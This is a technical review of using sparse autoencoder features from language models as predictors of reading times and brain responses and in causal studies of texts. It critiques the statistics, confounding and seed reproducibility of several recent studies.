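On the data used for fitting, the full model can't do worse, because it could set the extra coefficients to zero. Even useless columns will fit some noise. In large samples, twice the gain from k useless columns follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, which has a mean of k. The expected gain by chance is therefore k/2, or 0.5 for one column and 25 for 50 columns, so interpreting a gain requires knowing how many columns were added.

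Results also depend on what the baseline includes. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) includes the length and frequency of the current word and the two before it, because a difficult word can slow down the reading of the next one. It also lets the effect of each baseline variable differ between readers. If the effect of the variable being tested is not allowed to differ in the same way, many observations from a few readers can make its average effect look more certain than it is.

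### Semantic features and reading times

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared semantic SAE features with the full SAE dictionary as predictors of brain responses. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on GPT-2 XL and 32,768 on Llama-3.1-8B, then used GPT-4 to classify the features by type. At layer 24 of GPT-2 XL, 41% were classified as semantic, which means they respond to meaning rather than grammar or word form. In fMRI recordings of eight people listening to about six hours of stories, the semantic features alone reached an average correlation of 0.285, compared with 0.304 for the whole dictionary.

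For the study's main brain result, the researchers used three earlier research programmes to predict which of 25 pairings between five kinds of meaning and five brain regions would be strong. They chose ten, such as emotion with the anterior temporal region. Seven of the 25 pairings were significant, including six of the ten predicted. If the pairings were independent, the probability of a match this good by chance would be 0.007, but they probably aren't independent, because all the regions responded to the same stories. The paper also contradicts these counts by listing eight significant pairings, all of them predicted.

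For the reading-time test, they used the Natural Stories corpus, in which 181 people read stories one word at a time, and the Provo corpus, which records the eye movements of 84 people. Their baseline included each word's frequency, length and position, the previous word's frequency and length, and two simple measures of surprisal. They then added the semantic features, compressed into 50 principal components. The last column of the table is this report's own calculation from the reported gains, assuming 50 added coefficients.

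| Added to the baseline | Gain in log-likelihood | Reported p-value | p-value with 50 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic features, Natural Stories | 38.4 | < 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Semantic features, Provo gaze duration | 24.7 | < 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Semantic features, Provo total reading time | 31.2 | < 0.001 | 0.11 |
| Random non-semantic features, Natural Stories | 2.1 | 0.34 | > 0.999 |

The figures 38.4 and 2.1 don't fit the described method, so the contrast between them isn't as decisive as it looks. Adding 50 uninformative columns should produce a gain of about 25, and almost never one as small as 2.1. A p-value of 0.34 for that gain would fit roughly four added coefficients. If the semantic features really entered as 50 columns, their gain in Natural Stories is moderate evidence, and their gains in Provo could easily have arisen by chance. The paper doesn't give the degrees of freedom,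 so readers can't tell which figures are wrong.

Guo and colleagues also report a gain of 12.8 beyond word norms, which are people's ratings of individual words for concreteness, pleasantness, emotional intensity and social content. They conclude that the features capture meaning in context that these ratings miss. But they describe replacing the features with the norms, so neither model is nested in the other. A direct test would add the features to a baseline that already includes the norms. If this added 50 columns, chance alone should produce a gain about twice as large as 12.8.

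The features could also help to predict reading times because they reflect predictability that the surprisal controls miss. One control ignores context and the other uses only the previous four words, whereas the model that produces the features can use much more of the story. For example, if a character's name is predictable from an earlier paragraph, a feature that reflects this could help to predict that the name is read quickly. Surprisal computed from the full context would be a stricter control.

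Scoring the models on held-out text would remove the advantage that extra predictors gain by fitting noise. Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing for Reading Times* with dense activations from mGPT, a multilingual model that represents each token with 2,048 numbers. On Provo, surprisal lowered the squared error in gaze duration (the time spent on a word before first leaving it) by 40 square milliseconds, and activations from the best layer lowered it by 57. For total reading time, which includes rereading, surprisal lowered the error by 291 and the best layer by 198. The scores varied widely between folds, but surprisal, a single number, was at least competitive with the 2,048 activations, even though the best of the 24 layers was chosen using the same scores.

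### Controlling for the number of dimensions

Testing on held-out data doesn't solve every problem with large sets of predictors. In *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) confirmed on three of five datasets that activations from larger models predict human responses better. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, so they repeated the test with untrained Pythia models, whose weights are random. On four of the five datasets, larger untrained models also predicted better at every depth the researchers tested.

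They then subtracted each untrained model's score from that of its trained counterpart to measure the contribution of training. This contribution shrank as models grew, significantly in 14 of 20 tests, and fell to zero on three datasets at around a few billion parameters. It shrank because the untrained models caught up with the trained ones, which kept their predictive power.

A model with random weights can improve predictions on held-out text because it still turns each word and its context into a consistent vector of numbers. With enough of these numbers, a regression can reconstruct simple properties of the text. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and the number of words accounted for more than 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL could predict about brain responses. In Lin and colleagues' reading-time data, the vectors could also act as proxies for word length and frequency, because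 the baseline included only a word's position in its sentence.

An SAE dictionary increases the number of columns much further, from 1,600 to 16,384 in GPT-2 XL and from 2,304 to about 32,000 in Gemma-2-2B. The encoder also sets low scores to zero, which lets a linear regression on the features fit patterns that a linear regression on the dense activations can't. A large dictionary could therefore predict better without having found more meaningful concepts. Guo and colleagues partly control for this. The same number of random features reached a correlation of 0.198, well below the semantic features' 0.285, and a random projection to 847 dimensions reached 0.201. But the 847 comes from the participation ratio,

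(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the data's principal components. It equals k when k components share the variance equally. The paper puts the ratio for the semantic features themselves at about 1,200, so the projection had too few dimensions for a fair match.

The comparison with random features suggests that the semantic features are better predictors than others in the same dictionary. It doesn't measure how much training the language model contributes, because both groups come from a trained model. Lin and colleagues recommend an untrained copy of the model as the standard baseline, which here would need its own dictionary. Random dictionaries would separately test the SAE's contribution.

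More dimensions can also indicate richer content. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) finds that a layer's intrinsic dimension, a measure of how complex its features are, strongly predicts how well the layer explains brain responses. This relationship develops during training, which the paper attributes to the model learning more abstract meanings. An untrained copy of the model has the same number of columns but none of that learning, so comparing the two can help separate the effect of richer content from the effect of having more columns.

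Having many candidate features can also put a dictionary at a disadvantage. Lepori and colleagues found that the first 128 Matryoshka features predicted brain responses better than the other 30,000 or so combined, and concluded that the brain's language areas track general features rather than fine-grained ones. But 122 of the first 128 features were ever active on the 200 sentences, compared with 10,846 of the rest. With 160 training sentences, the strongest chance correlation would usually be about 0.22 among 122 independent noise features and 0.32 among 10,846, so noise features could easily be selected over a useful fine-grained one.

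The researchers show that the later sets contain enough active features to make prediction possible, but this doesn't make the search equal across sets. Each of the dictionary's five sets has between 37 and 51 features that are active on at least 50 sentences, so restricting the regressions to those features would make the comparison nearly equal. The general features also did best in the story data, which has several times as many measurements, so selection noise is probably not the whole explanation.

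### Similarity between brains and models

The token-count features predict brain responses in all eight participants, even though they depend on how Gemma's tokenizer divides rare words and nothing suggests that the brain divides words the same way. They presumably work because rare words are also harder for people to process. Model features can therefore predict brain responses as long as the model and the brain respond to related properties of a sentence, even if they process it differently.

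If a feature still improves predictions after controls for length, frequency, position and surprisal, and its description is right, the result supports the claim that the brain region and the model both distinguish, for example, sentences about scenes from other sentences. They could do so by entirely different computations. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* warns against concluding that the brain predicts upcoming words just because a model trained to do so predicts brain activity. It argues that a failure to predict is more informative, since a model equivalent to the brain should succeed. Even a failure can have other causes, such as noisy recordings or too few sentences.

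Simpler predictors also account for much of the apparent similarity between language models and the brain in some well-known datasets. Hadidi and colleagues combined position and word count with GloVe, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In the one dataset where GloVe improved on position and word count, the combination accounted for over 85% of the variance in brain responses that GPT-2 XL explained. In the other two, position and word count alone accounted for over 80% of it in one and nearly all of it in the other. The researchers don't extend this conclusion to the whole field, because newer studies use longer stories and collect much more data per person. They also note that position may reflect meaning, since brain activity can build up as a sentence becomes clearer.

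Prediction in one direction, from model features to brain responses, also misses whatever the brain represents and the model doesn't. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that language models fail to account for brain responses to stories mainly where the content involves social and emotional understanding or physical common sense. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on data about these topics improved its predictions. *Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features* proposes learning one set of sparse features from brain responses and model activations together, then labelling each as shared, specific to the brain or specific to the model. Since the labels depend on how much each feature contributes to prediction, a "shared" feature could still track sentence length.

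## Randomised experiments and adjustment for confounders

An editor who learns that headlines about surprise get more clicks will want to know whether adding surprise to a headline would bring in more. A prediction can't answer this causal question by itself. Write Y(1) for the outcome under some treatment and Y(0) for the outcome in the same case without it. The average effect is

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

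We can't observe the same case both with and without the treatment. A prediction relies on the difference in average outcome between cases that happened to get the treatment and cases that didn't, E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0], where Y is the outcome and T is 1 for treated cases and 0 for the rest. This difference equals the average treatment effect τ if a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, because the two groups then differ only in the treatment and by chance.

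SAE features can have three roles in a causal study.

| The feature is | Example | Causal question |
|---|---|---|
| The result of a treatment | Half the participants read a message, then everyone writes about inflation | Which concepts does the message make people mention more or less? |
| The treatment | Readers see replies with more or fewer insults | How do insults change readers' opinions? |
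| A stand-in for a confounder | An article's topic affects both the device people read it on and whether they share it | How does the device affect sharing, for articles on similar topics? |

Randomising the message is enough to answer the question about inflation. It isn't enough to answer the one about insults, because an experimenter can only assign whole texts. In the last example, nobody assigned the devices.

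### One effect, many features

Suppose a treatment raises one feature by 0.5 standard deviations. The dictionary doesn't separate concepts cleanly, so the treatment also raises a thousand related features by 0.05 standard deviations each. If n people are split equally between treatment and control, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 2/√n standard deviations. A Bonferroni correction for 10,000 features sets the significance threshold at about 4.6 standard errors. With 1,000 people, the main feature averages 7.9 standard errors, well above the threshold, and the related features average 0.8. With 100,000 people, the related features also average 7.9, and nearly all of them pass the threshold.

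The treatment really does change the averages of these extra features, so they aren't false positives in the usual sense. But a researcher would see a thousand effects where there is one. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello, 2025) calls this overlap between features entanglement, and proves that every entangled feature eventually passes the significance test as the trial or the effect grows. The Bonferroni correction can't prevent this because its cut-off doesn't rise with the number of people in the trial.

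Their solution, Neural Effect Search (NES), finds one effect at a time:

1. Test every feature for a difference between the treated and control groups, with a Bonferroni correction.
2. Among the features that pass, select the one with the largest estimated effect.
3. Split the whole sample at the median of the selected feature, ignoring who got the treatment.
4. Estimate the effect on each remaining feature separately within each part of the sample, and average the estimates in proportion to the size of the parts.
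5. Repeat, splitting by all the features selected so far, until no feature passes.

Suppose a treatment raises the share of photographs showing glasses from 30% to 70%, and one feature is active exactly when there are glasses. Another feature, for books, is active on 20% of photographs with glasses and 10% of those without, in both the treated and control groups. Overall, it is active on 17% of the treated photographs and 13% of the controls, an apparent effect of 4 percentage points. This apparent effect disappears when the two groups are compared separately for photographs with and without the glasses feature active.

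With a less accurate glasses feature, part of the books feature's apparent effect would remain. If the glasses feature misses a fifth of the glasses, the photographs on which it is inactive still include more glasses in the treated group, and the books feature keeps an apparent effect of about 1.4 points, which a large enough trial would also detect. Mencattini and colleagues prove that NES finds exactly one feature per real effect in large samples, but the proof assumes that the selected features fully account for the effects already found.

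Splitting by something that the treatment has changed can also create false effects. Suppose the selected feature is active on photographs with glasses or a smile, and half the people smile in both groups, but fewer people wear glasses in the control group. Among photographs where the feature is active, 77% of the control ones would then show a smile, compared with 59% of the treated ones, and NES would estimate that the treatment reduces smiling by about 14 points. The proof assumes that this kind of bias is small compared with the real effects.

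### Tests on photographs and ants

Mencattini and colleagues tested NES on photographs of celebrities with known attributes. They simulated a treatment that made glasses and hats more common, sampled photographs to match, and trained an SAE with 9,216 features on representations from an image model. For each attribute, they counted only the most accurate feature as a correct finding. A second feature that also detected hats well would therefore count as an error, which favours NES.

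As the simulated trials grew, every method found both correct features, but the standard tests also returned more and more entangled ones. NES largely avoided this. When the researchers took only the top two features from each method, NES found both effects most of the time, while the others usually found the stronger effect and then a feature entangled with it. In very small trials with weak effects, entanglement wasn't a problem, and less conservative methods could be preferable.

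The results held for another image model and for dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 features. They depended more on how the SAE enforced sparsity. With TopK, the best feature for hats had an F1 of 0.84. With JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold, the best F1 was 0.27 and no feature clearly represented hats, so NES had no single correct feature to find. A researcher exploring a real trial can't check for this problem in advance, because checking requires labels for the effects that the trial is supposed to reveal.

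The real trial concerned how ants protect one another from disease. Biologists randomly assigned ants to a treatment or a control substance and filmed them in groups of three, producing 44 videos. Mencattini and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,608 features on the videos and ran NES without the Bonferroni correction because the sample was small. NES returned two features, one of which was the SAE's best predictor of grooming, with an F1 of 0.40. Earlier analyses of hand-labelled videos had also found an effect on grooming. Without those analyses, the evidence would be weak, because uncorrected tests on thousands of features produce many false positives.

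The other feature responds to a black mark in the background. By chance, every video showing the mark came from the same treatment group. Mencattini and colleagues consider the finding useful because it reveals a weakness in the experiment. But it isn't a treatment effect, because the treatment can't have caused a mark on the background. A biologist can see this immediately, but a chance difference in the ants' size or activity would be easier to mistake for an effect.

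### Carlson's reanalyses of economics experiments

Carlson applied his testing procedure, which limits the probability of k or more false findings, to written answers from published experiments. The features came from layer 12 of a Gemma model, and Claude wrote their descriptions.

| Treatment | Texts | Features tested | Findings with k = 1 | Findings with k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an expert's account of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
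| Reading a news article about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Seeing that someone read an article before joining a campaign | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Access to ChatGPT for writing an email | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

Peter Andre and colleagues gave some Americans an expert's account of how pent-up demand after the pandemic had caused inflation. The next day, participants explained inflation in their own words. The researchers coded the answers by hand and found that mentions of pent-up demand rose by 37.8 percentage points, while mentions of the energy crisis fell by 7.9. Carlson's procedure replicated the main result without hand-coding. A feature described as "words like 'consumer,' 'demand,' 'spending'" rose by nearly the same amount as mentions of pent-up demand.

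It also qualified the result about energy. No energy feature fell significantly, but features for the war in Ukraine and for international actors did. Carlson suggests that the message turned people's attention from global causes to domestic ones. That is plausible, but the lack of a significant fall in energy features is weak evidence for it. For a feature active in a fifth of the answers, an effect would need to be about 10 percentage points to remain significant after correcting for so many tests, so a real fall of 7.9 points could easily go undetected.

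The new findings included more words about greed and more references to Joe Biden taking office, though the message was about neither. Carlson interprets this as a message about the American economy strengthening domestic explanations that people already held. In the news-article experiment, the procedure reproduced the original study's finding of more talk about supply and demand, and added a new finding about labour shortages.

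In the campaign experiment, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked participants why another person had joined a campaign against defunding the police. Some participants learned that this person had first read an article supporting the campaign's position. In the original analysis of short phrases, these participants used words such as "article" and "read" more often. Carlson found the same pattern, as well as increases of nearly 10 points in references to academic credentials and about 7 points in references to being persuaded. He points out that the original researchers had needed further experiments to study credibility and persuasion. However, his findings only show what participants wrote, not that a less credible article would have provided a weaker excuse for joining.

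In Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang's email experiment, access to ChatGPT raised the average grade for writing by 18% across the full study. Carlson looked for the reason in emails by managers and human-resources staff. With access, empathetic and reassuring language became more common, and informal words and exclamation marks became rarer. These changes could explain the better grades, but the experiment randomised access to ChatGPT, which changed many things at once. Testing whether reassurance improves grades would require an experiment that varies reassurance separately.

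Entanglement also occurs in the emails, where three of the features that passed respond to the same phrase, "I hope this email finds you well". Carlson's plots group findings with similar descriptions, but his procedure has no equivalent of NES's splitting step, so the 128 findings from 138 emails represent far fewer separate effects.

### Generating texts that differ in one feature

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) propose a way to vary one property of a text. They started with three labelled collections: comments at Californian council meetings (civil or uncivil), American political advertisements (Republican or Democratic) and Reddit comments about social groups (hostile or supportive). In each, they looked for features whose average activation differed between the two labels, fitted lasso regressions with different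 numbers of these features, and ranked the features by how consistently they had large coefficients. They then chose the final features by hand, using published descriptions.

To produce the texts, they asked a language model to reply to a comment or advertisement while they changed its activations at every token to

x′ = x + α‖x‖vⱼ,

where vⱼ is the decoder direction of feature j, ‖x‖ is the length of the activation vector and α sets the strength. They used 25 strengths for each of 300 texts and repeated this for 81 combinations of feature, model and collection, which produced 607,500 replies. They scored each feature by how steadily its measured intensity rose with α and by how coherent the replies remained. Features from middle layers usually scored best. The treatment group consisted of the fifth of replies with the highest intensity, and the control group of the fifth with the lowest.

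In one published example, steering with a feature for insults changed the position of a model's reply as well as its tone. The model was replying to a comment that supports a ban on leaf blowers. Without steering, the reply strongly supports the ban. At a steering strength of 0.2, the reply is still polite but raises objections to the ban. At 0.5, it insults the commenter and calls their advocacy irrelevant.

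Suppose readers now rate how much they agree with each reply, on a scale from 0 to 100. Imagine that insults lower agreement by 10 points, and that each step on a 10-step scale of opposition to the ban lowers it by another 4. If the average opposition is 3 in the control replies and 6 in the insulting ones, the difference in agreement will be

−10 − 4 × (6 − 3) = −22.

Showing the replies to readers at random doesn't remove this bias, because it ensures only that the readers are comparable, and the replies still differ in their opposition to the ban. The Upworthy headline experiments have the same limitation.

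### Overlap

An obvious remedy is to compare only replies that are otherwise similar, for example by controlling for an embedding of each reply. This requires overlap, meaning that for any values X of the controls, both treated and untreated cases are possible:

0 < Pr(T = 1 | X) < 1.

A good embedding of a reply also represents how insulting the reply is, so it predicts the treatment almost perfectly. As a result, there are no polite replies with the same embedding to compare with the insulting ones.

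Feldman and colleagues' estimator makes the problem visible. It chooses a function h, the estimated effect for each kind of text, to minimise

Σᵢ [(Yᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ)) − h(Xᵢ)(Tᵢ − π̂(Xᵢ))]²,

where μ̂ predicts the outcome from the controls and π̂ predicts the probability of treatment. If the controls reveal the treatment, Tᵢ − π̂(Xᵢ) is zero for every text, and every possible effect fits equally well. In simulations with a true average effect of 5, controlling for the full embedding gave an average error of about 4.

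The proposed solution is to remove information about the treatment from the embedding before using it as a control. One version predicts each coordinate from T and subtracts the prediction, and the other drops the direction along which the embeddings vary most. For features that responded well to steering, both reduced the average error to between 1.0 and 1.6, depending on the language model. For features that responded poorly, the first version sometimes produced very large errors, averaging 379 for one model.

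These simulations are a favourable test. Since T is either 0 or 1, removing the part of a coordinate that T predicts amounts to subtracting each group's average. In the leaf-blower example, this would subtract 3 from the opposition scores of the control replies and 6 from those of the insulting ones, leaving both groups with an average of zero. The control variables would no longer contain the difference that causes the bias, so a linear regression would return −22 again. Feldman and colleagues prove that the bias is small if the texts' other properties differ little between the groups once the control variables are held fixed, but subtracting averages doesn't make this true.

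The simulation doesn't reveal the problem because Feldman and colleagues computed the outcomes from the embeddings after the subtraction, so the difference between group averages had no influence on the outcomes. The plain difference in outcomes between the two groups should also do fairly well under these conditions, but they don't report it. Nobody rated the replies, so the study provides a method for making and comparing texts but no estimate of how a feature affects readers.

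### Features as stand-ins for confounders

When the treatment isn't randomised, researchers have to adjust for confounders, which affect both the treatment and the outcome. Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, consider cases where the confounding information is in a text, such as the topic of an article that people read on a phone or a computer. They assume that the text contains all of this information, that the SAE preserves it, that there is overlap, and that the effect is the same for everyone. They also assume that the text predates the treatment, since adjusting for something the treatment has changed can remove part of the effect.

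The assumptions about information and overlap are hard to satisfy together, because a richer representation is more likely to include the confounder but leaves fewer texts that are alike. With 128 features sorted into three levels each (inactive, low and high), there are 3¹²⁸ possible combinations, or about 10⁶¹, so almost every text has a unique combination.

Zhong and colleagues therefore use a lasso to select a subset of features that predict the treatment. They relax its penalty until a test on separate texts shows no evidence that the remaining features would improve the prediction. They then match treated and untreated texts that have the same levels on every selected feature.

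This procedure can select features that make the effect harder to estimate. Suppose articles written for a publisher's phone app end with a standard line that has no influence on sharing. A feature for that line isn't a confounder, so leaving it out causes no bias. But if it predicts the device with 99% accuracy, an estimate that controls for it relies on the 1% of articles where the prediction is wrong, and its standard error is about five times as large as with an even split between devices. If the feature predicts the device perfectly, no matches remain. Selecting features by how well they predict the outcome would help to exclude this one, but Zhong and colleagues leave that to later work.

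They tested the method on newsgroup posts and European Union laws with known topics. They simulated treatments and outcomes that depended on these topics, with a true effect of 2, and repeated each simulation 100 times. The table gives the average bias, with the share of treated texts that were matched in brackets.

| Confounder | No adjustment | Matching on a topic model | Matching on all SAE features | Matching on selected SAE features |
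|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer posts | 0.153 | 0.115 (2.2%) | 0.036 (0.29%) | 0.031 (15.3%) |
| Religion posts | 0.087 | 0.047 (2.4%) | 0.006 (0.40%) | 0.039 (81.6%) |
| Computer, religion or other | 0.157 | 0.104 (2.1%) | 0.021 (0.30%) | 0.027 (4.8%) |
| Five labels for EU laws | 0.286 | 0.034 (20.9%) | 0.034 (0.25%) | 0.031 (0.42%) |

SAE features removed most of the bias in nearly every case, and they did better than the topic model on the newsgroup posts. That advantage depends partly on the cutoff between low and high values. When the researchers moved the cutoff from the median of the positive values to the 80th percentile, the topic model's bias on the newsgroup posts fell to 0.041, 0.010 and 0.026, close to the SAE results or better. With the median cutoff, the topic model's estimates on the EU laws were also less variable, because it kept far more of the texts.

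Matching on all the features discards more than 99% of the treated texts. This does no harm in the simulation, where the effect is 2 for every text, but in a real study the effect on the few texts with a match could differ greatly from the effect on the rest. Selection keeps more texts, but on the newsgroup posts its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 65% to 77% of the time.

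Zhong and colleagues also tried double machine learning, which predicts the treatment and the outcome from the text and then relates the residuals, much as Feldman and colleagues' estimator does. In every setting, adjusting with the dense embeddings that the SAE was trained on produced a larger bias than not adjusting. SAE features reduced the bias to between 0.03 and 0.05 on the newsgroup posts and 0.13 on the laws. But none of the confidence intervals contained the true effect with any representation. All the simulated confounders were topics, which SAE features represent well, so the results may not extend to confounders such as tone or writing quality.

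### Randomisation and descriptions

Random assignment supports the claim that the message about inflation changed how often feature 1174 was active. The claim that people talked more about consumer demand also requires the feature's description to be accurate. Carlson checks each description by having a language model apply it to held-out answers, and calls a finding well interpreted if the model's marks agree with the feature more than 75% of the time. This standard is lenient for rare features. If a feature is active in 5% of answers, a description that the model applies to none of them would still produce 95% agreement. Carlson defines precision and recall, which would reveal this failure, but doesn't report them.

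A more direct check, used in HypotheSAEs, is to test the description itself by comparing how many answers in each group mention consumer demand. Because assignment was random, the difference estimates the message's effect on how often answers mention this concept, provided the annotators don't know which group each answer came from.

An inaccurate description can mislead more seriously when the treatment is text, because readers respond to everything in the text. Feldman and colleagues measure a reply's intensity along the feature's own direction, so this measure can't show whether the direction also encodes sarcasm or opposition to the ban. People could rate the replies for each of these before the experiment.

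Adjustment for confounders can succeed even if every feature description is wrong, as long as the features contain the confounding information. Descriptions are useful mainly for noticing that an expected confounder is missing, and are a poor guide to what the confounders are. When the true confounder was whether a post was about computers, Zhong and colleagues' method selected a feature for yeast infections in 79 of 100 simulations and one for professional baseball in 75, presumably because posts on those subjects are rarely about computers.

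## Retraining and random-feature tests of the dictionary

Most of the studies described so far rely on a single dictionary. An SAE's training starts from random values set by a seed, which is unrelated to the subject being studied. If another seed gave a dictionary with no feature for surprise, the claim that this feature predicts headline clicks would depend on the choice of seed.

### Matching features across seeds

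A dictionary's features have no natural order, so feature 212 in one run needn't correspond to feature 212 in the next. Researchers therefore match features by their decoder directions, the columns of V. The similarity between a direction d from one run and d′ from another is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(d, d′) = d · d′ / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖).

A cosine of 1 means the directions are identical. With 768 numbers per token, as in the smallest GPT-2, two random directions nearly always have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. Researchers usually count two features as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7. Such a match is very unlikely by chance, but it can still be loose, because at a cosine of 0.7 only about half of each direction's squared length (0.7² = 0.49) lies along the other.

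Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of the language model Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order for both and changed only the seed. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to match features one to one between the two dictionaries, maximizing the average cosine similarity. They did this once with decoder directions and once with encoder directions (the rows of Wₑ). They called a feature shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

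By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Larger dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight.

An unshared feature can still be meaningful. One example from Paulo and Belrose responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was a good predictor of where it would be active. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary responds to fragments of longer words. A concept may therefore be missing from a dictionary by chance, which is another reason not to conclude much from its absence among a study's predictors.

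### How much depends on the threshold

Two training runs can learn the same concept and still fail to match. Suppose each run learns a direction whose cosine with the concept's true direction is c, and their errors are unrelated. The cosine between the two learned directions is then about c². If c is 0.8, that cosine is only 0.64, so the two directions would count as different features under a matching threshold of 0.7.

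Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and used a simpler matching rule. A feature recurs in another run if any decoder direction in that run's dictionary has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features recurred in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. For every type of SAE they tested, raising the threshold reduced the share of features that recurred in nearly every run and increased the share that recurred in almost none.

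Sainsbury and colleagues used the same threshold and three seeds to get the 21% figure for their health-record model. They suggest that the model's small size partly explains the result, but Paulo and Belrose found more sharing in smaller models. The figure may also depend on the number of runs. If a feature had to recur in both of the other runs to count as shared, one with a 46% chance of recurring in each would qualify only 21% of the time.

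*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the criterion matters. The researchers trained four types of SAE on three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens, and then matched the features of each smaller run with those of the corresponding 500-million-token run. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B.

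| SAE type | Training tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Same partner, both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

(BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens, not for each token.) The same pair of dictionaries can therefore have 67% or 2% of their features in common, depending on the definition. The looser definition isn't useful alone because it can pair unrelated features. In one published pair, with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, a feature for medical words is matched with one that responds to mathematical expressions and code.

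Even these figures may overstate reproducibility across seeds. In two of the three published pairs, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same random values.

Other measures of quality depend much less on the amount of data. One is sparse probing, which picks the single feature that best separates examples with a concept from those without it, then measures how accurately that feature classifies new examples. In two of the ReLU dictionaries, this accuracy was 76% and 79% after training on 5 million tokens, compared with about 81% after 500 million. A researcher who trains a dictionary on a small collection could therefore get good predictions from features that a larger collection would not reproduce. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility when studying individual features. More data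 may not be enough, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8% of features recurred in almost no other run even after training on 10 billion tokens.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, identifies a cause of seed dependence. In many language models, a few coordinates take very large values on certain tokens, often the first one. In the ten models tested, the first principal component accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer. An SAE has to reconstruct this component well, but TopK allows endless ways of doing so.

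For example, suppose an activation is (12, 0, 0), entirely along the dominant direction. One run might learn the features (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), and another might learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). In either run, giving both features the value 10 reconstructs the activation exactly, because the parts outside the dominant direction cancel. But the cosine between any feature from the first run and any from the second is 0.36, so none match.

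Such features also seem important by the study's measure, which is how much the model's next-token predictions get worse when a feature is set to zero. In the example, removing (0.6, 0.8, 0) leaves a reconstruction of (6, −8, 0), with a large error in a coordinate that should be zero. In five of the ten models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In the two Gemma 2 models, most of the top features recurred.

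One remedy is to remove the dominant component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing dictionary, leaving out of the ranking any features that point partly along the dominant direction had a similar effect and excluded at most 4% of features. Penalising the size of the feature values also helps, because the pair in the example needs values totalling 20, while a single feature along (1, 0, 0) needs 12.

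A feature's importance to the model is different from its ability to predict an external outcome. On four text-classification tasks, probes on the 20 most informative features had almost the same average accuracy with and without this remedy. The 20 features could still change with the seed, because this result concerns only accuracy. Pooling adds another risk, because in Llama 3.1 8B the features that split the dominant component are active almost only on the marker that begins a text. Their mean over tokens would mostly measure the text's length, as with the first-token features in Lepori and colleagues' brain study.

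### Dictionaries with random parts

If training finds meaningful features, a dictionary that can't learn properly should predict much worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026) by holding parts of an SAE at or near random values. With a frozen decoder, the feature directions stay random while the encoder learns to use them. With a frozen encoder, the rows of Wₑ stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. In a third version, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

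The table gives sparse-probing accuracy for dictionaries of 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. Where the researchers tried two kinds of random values, the table shows the better result.

| Layer and SAE type | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Decoder kept near random | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12, BatchTopK | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
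| Layer 12, JumpReLU | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Layer 19, BatchTopK | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Layer 19, JumpReLU | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Across all the models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better than the random baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons. The best baseline was within 3 points of the trained SAE at layer 12, but the gap was 5 to 8 points at layer 19. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the random baselines match trained SAEs is therefore a fair summary of layer 12 but not of layer 19.

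The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for a study of external outcomes because the encoder alone determines the feature values that enter the regression. It scores 5 to 11 points below the trained SAE, so training helps, but random encoders still achieve about 60% to 75% of the trained SAE's margin over guessing.

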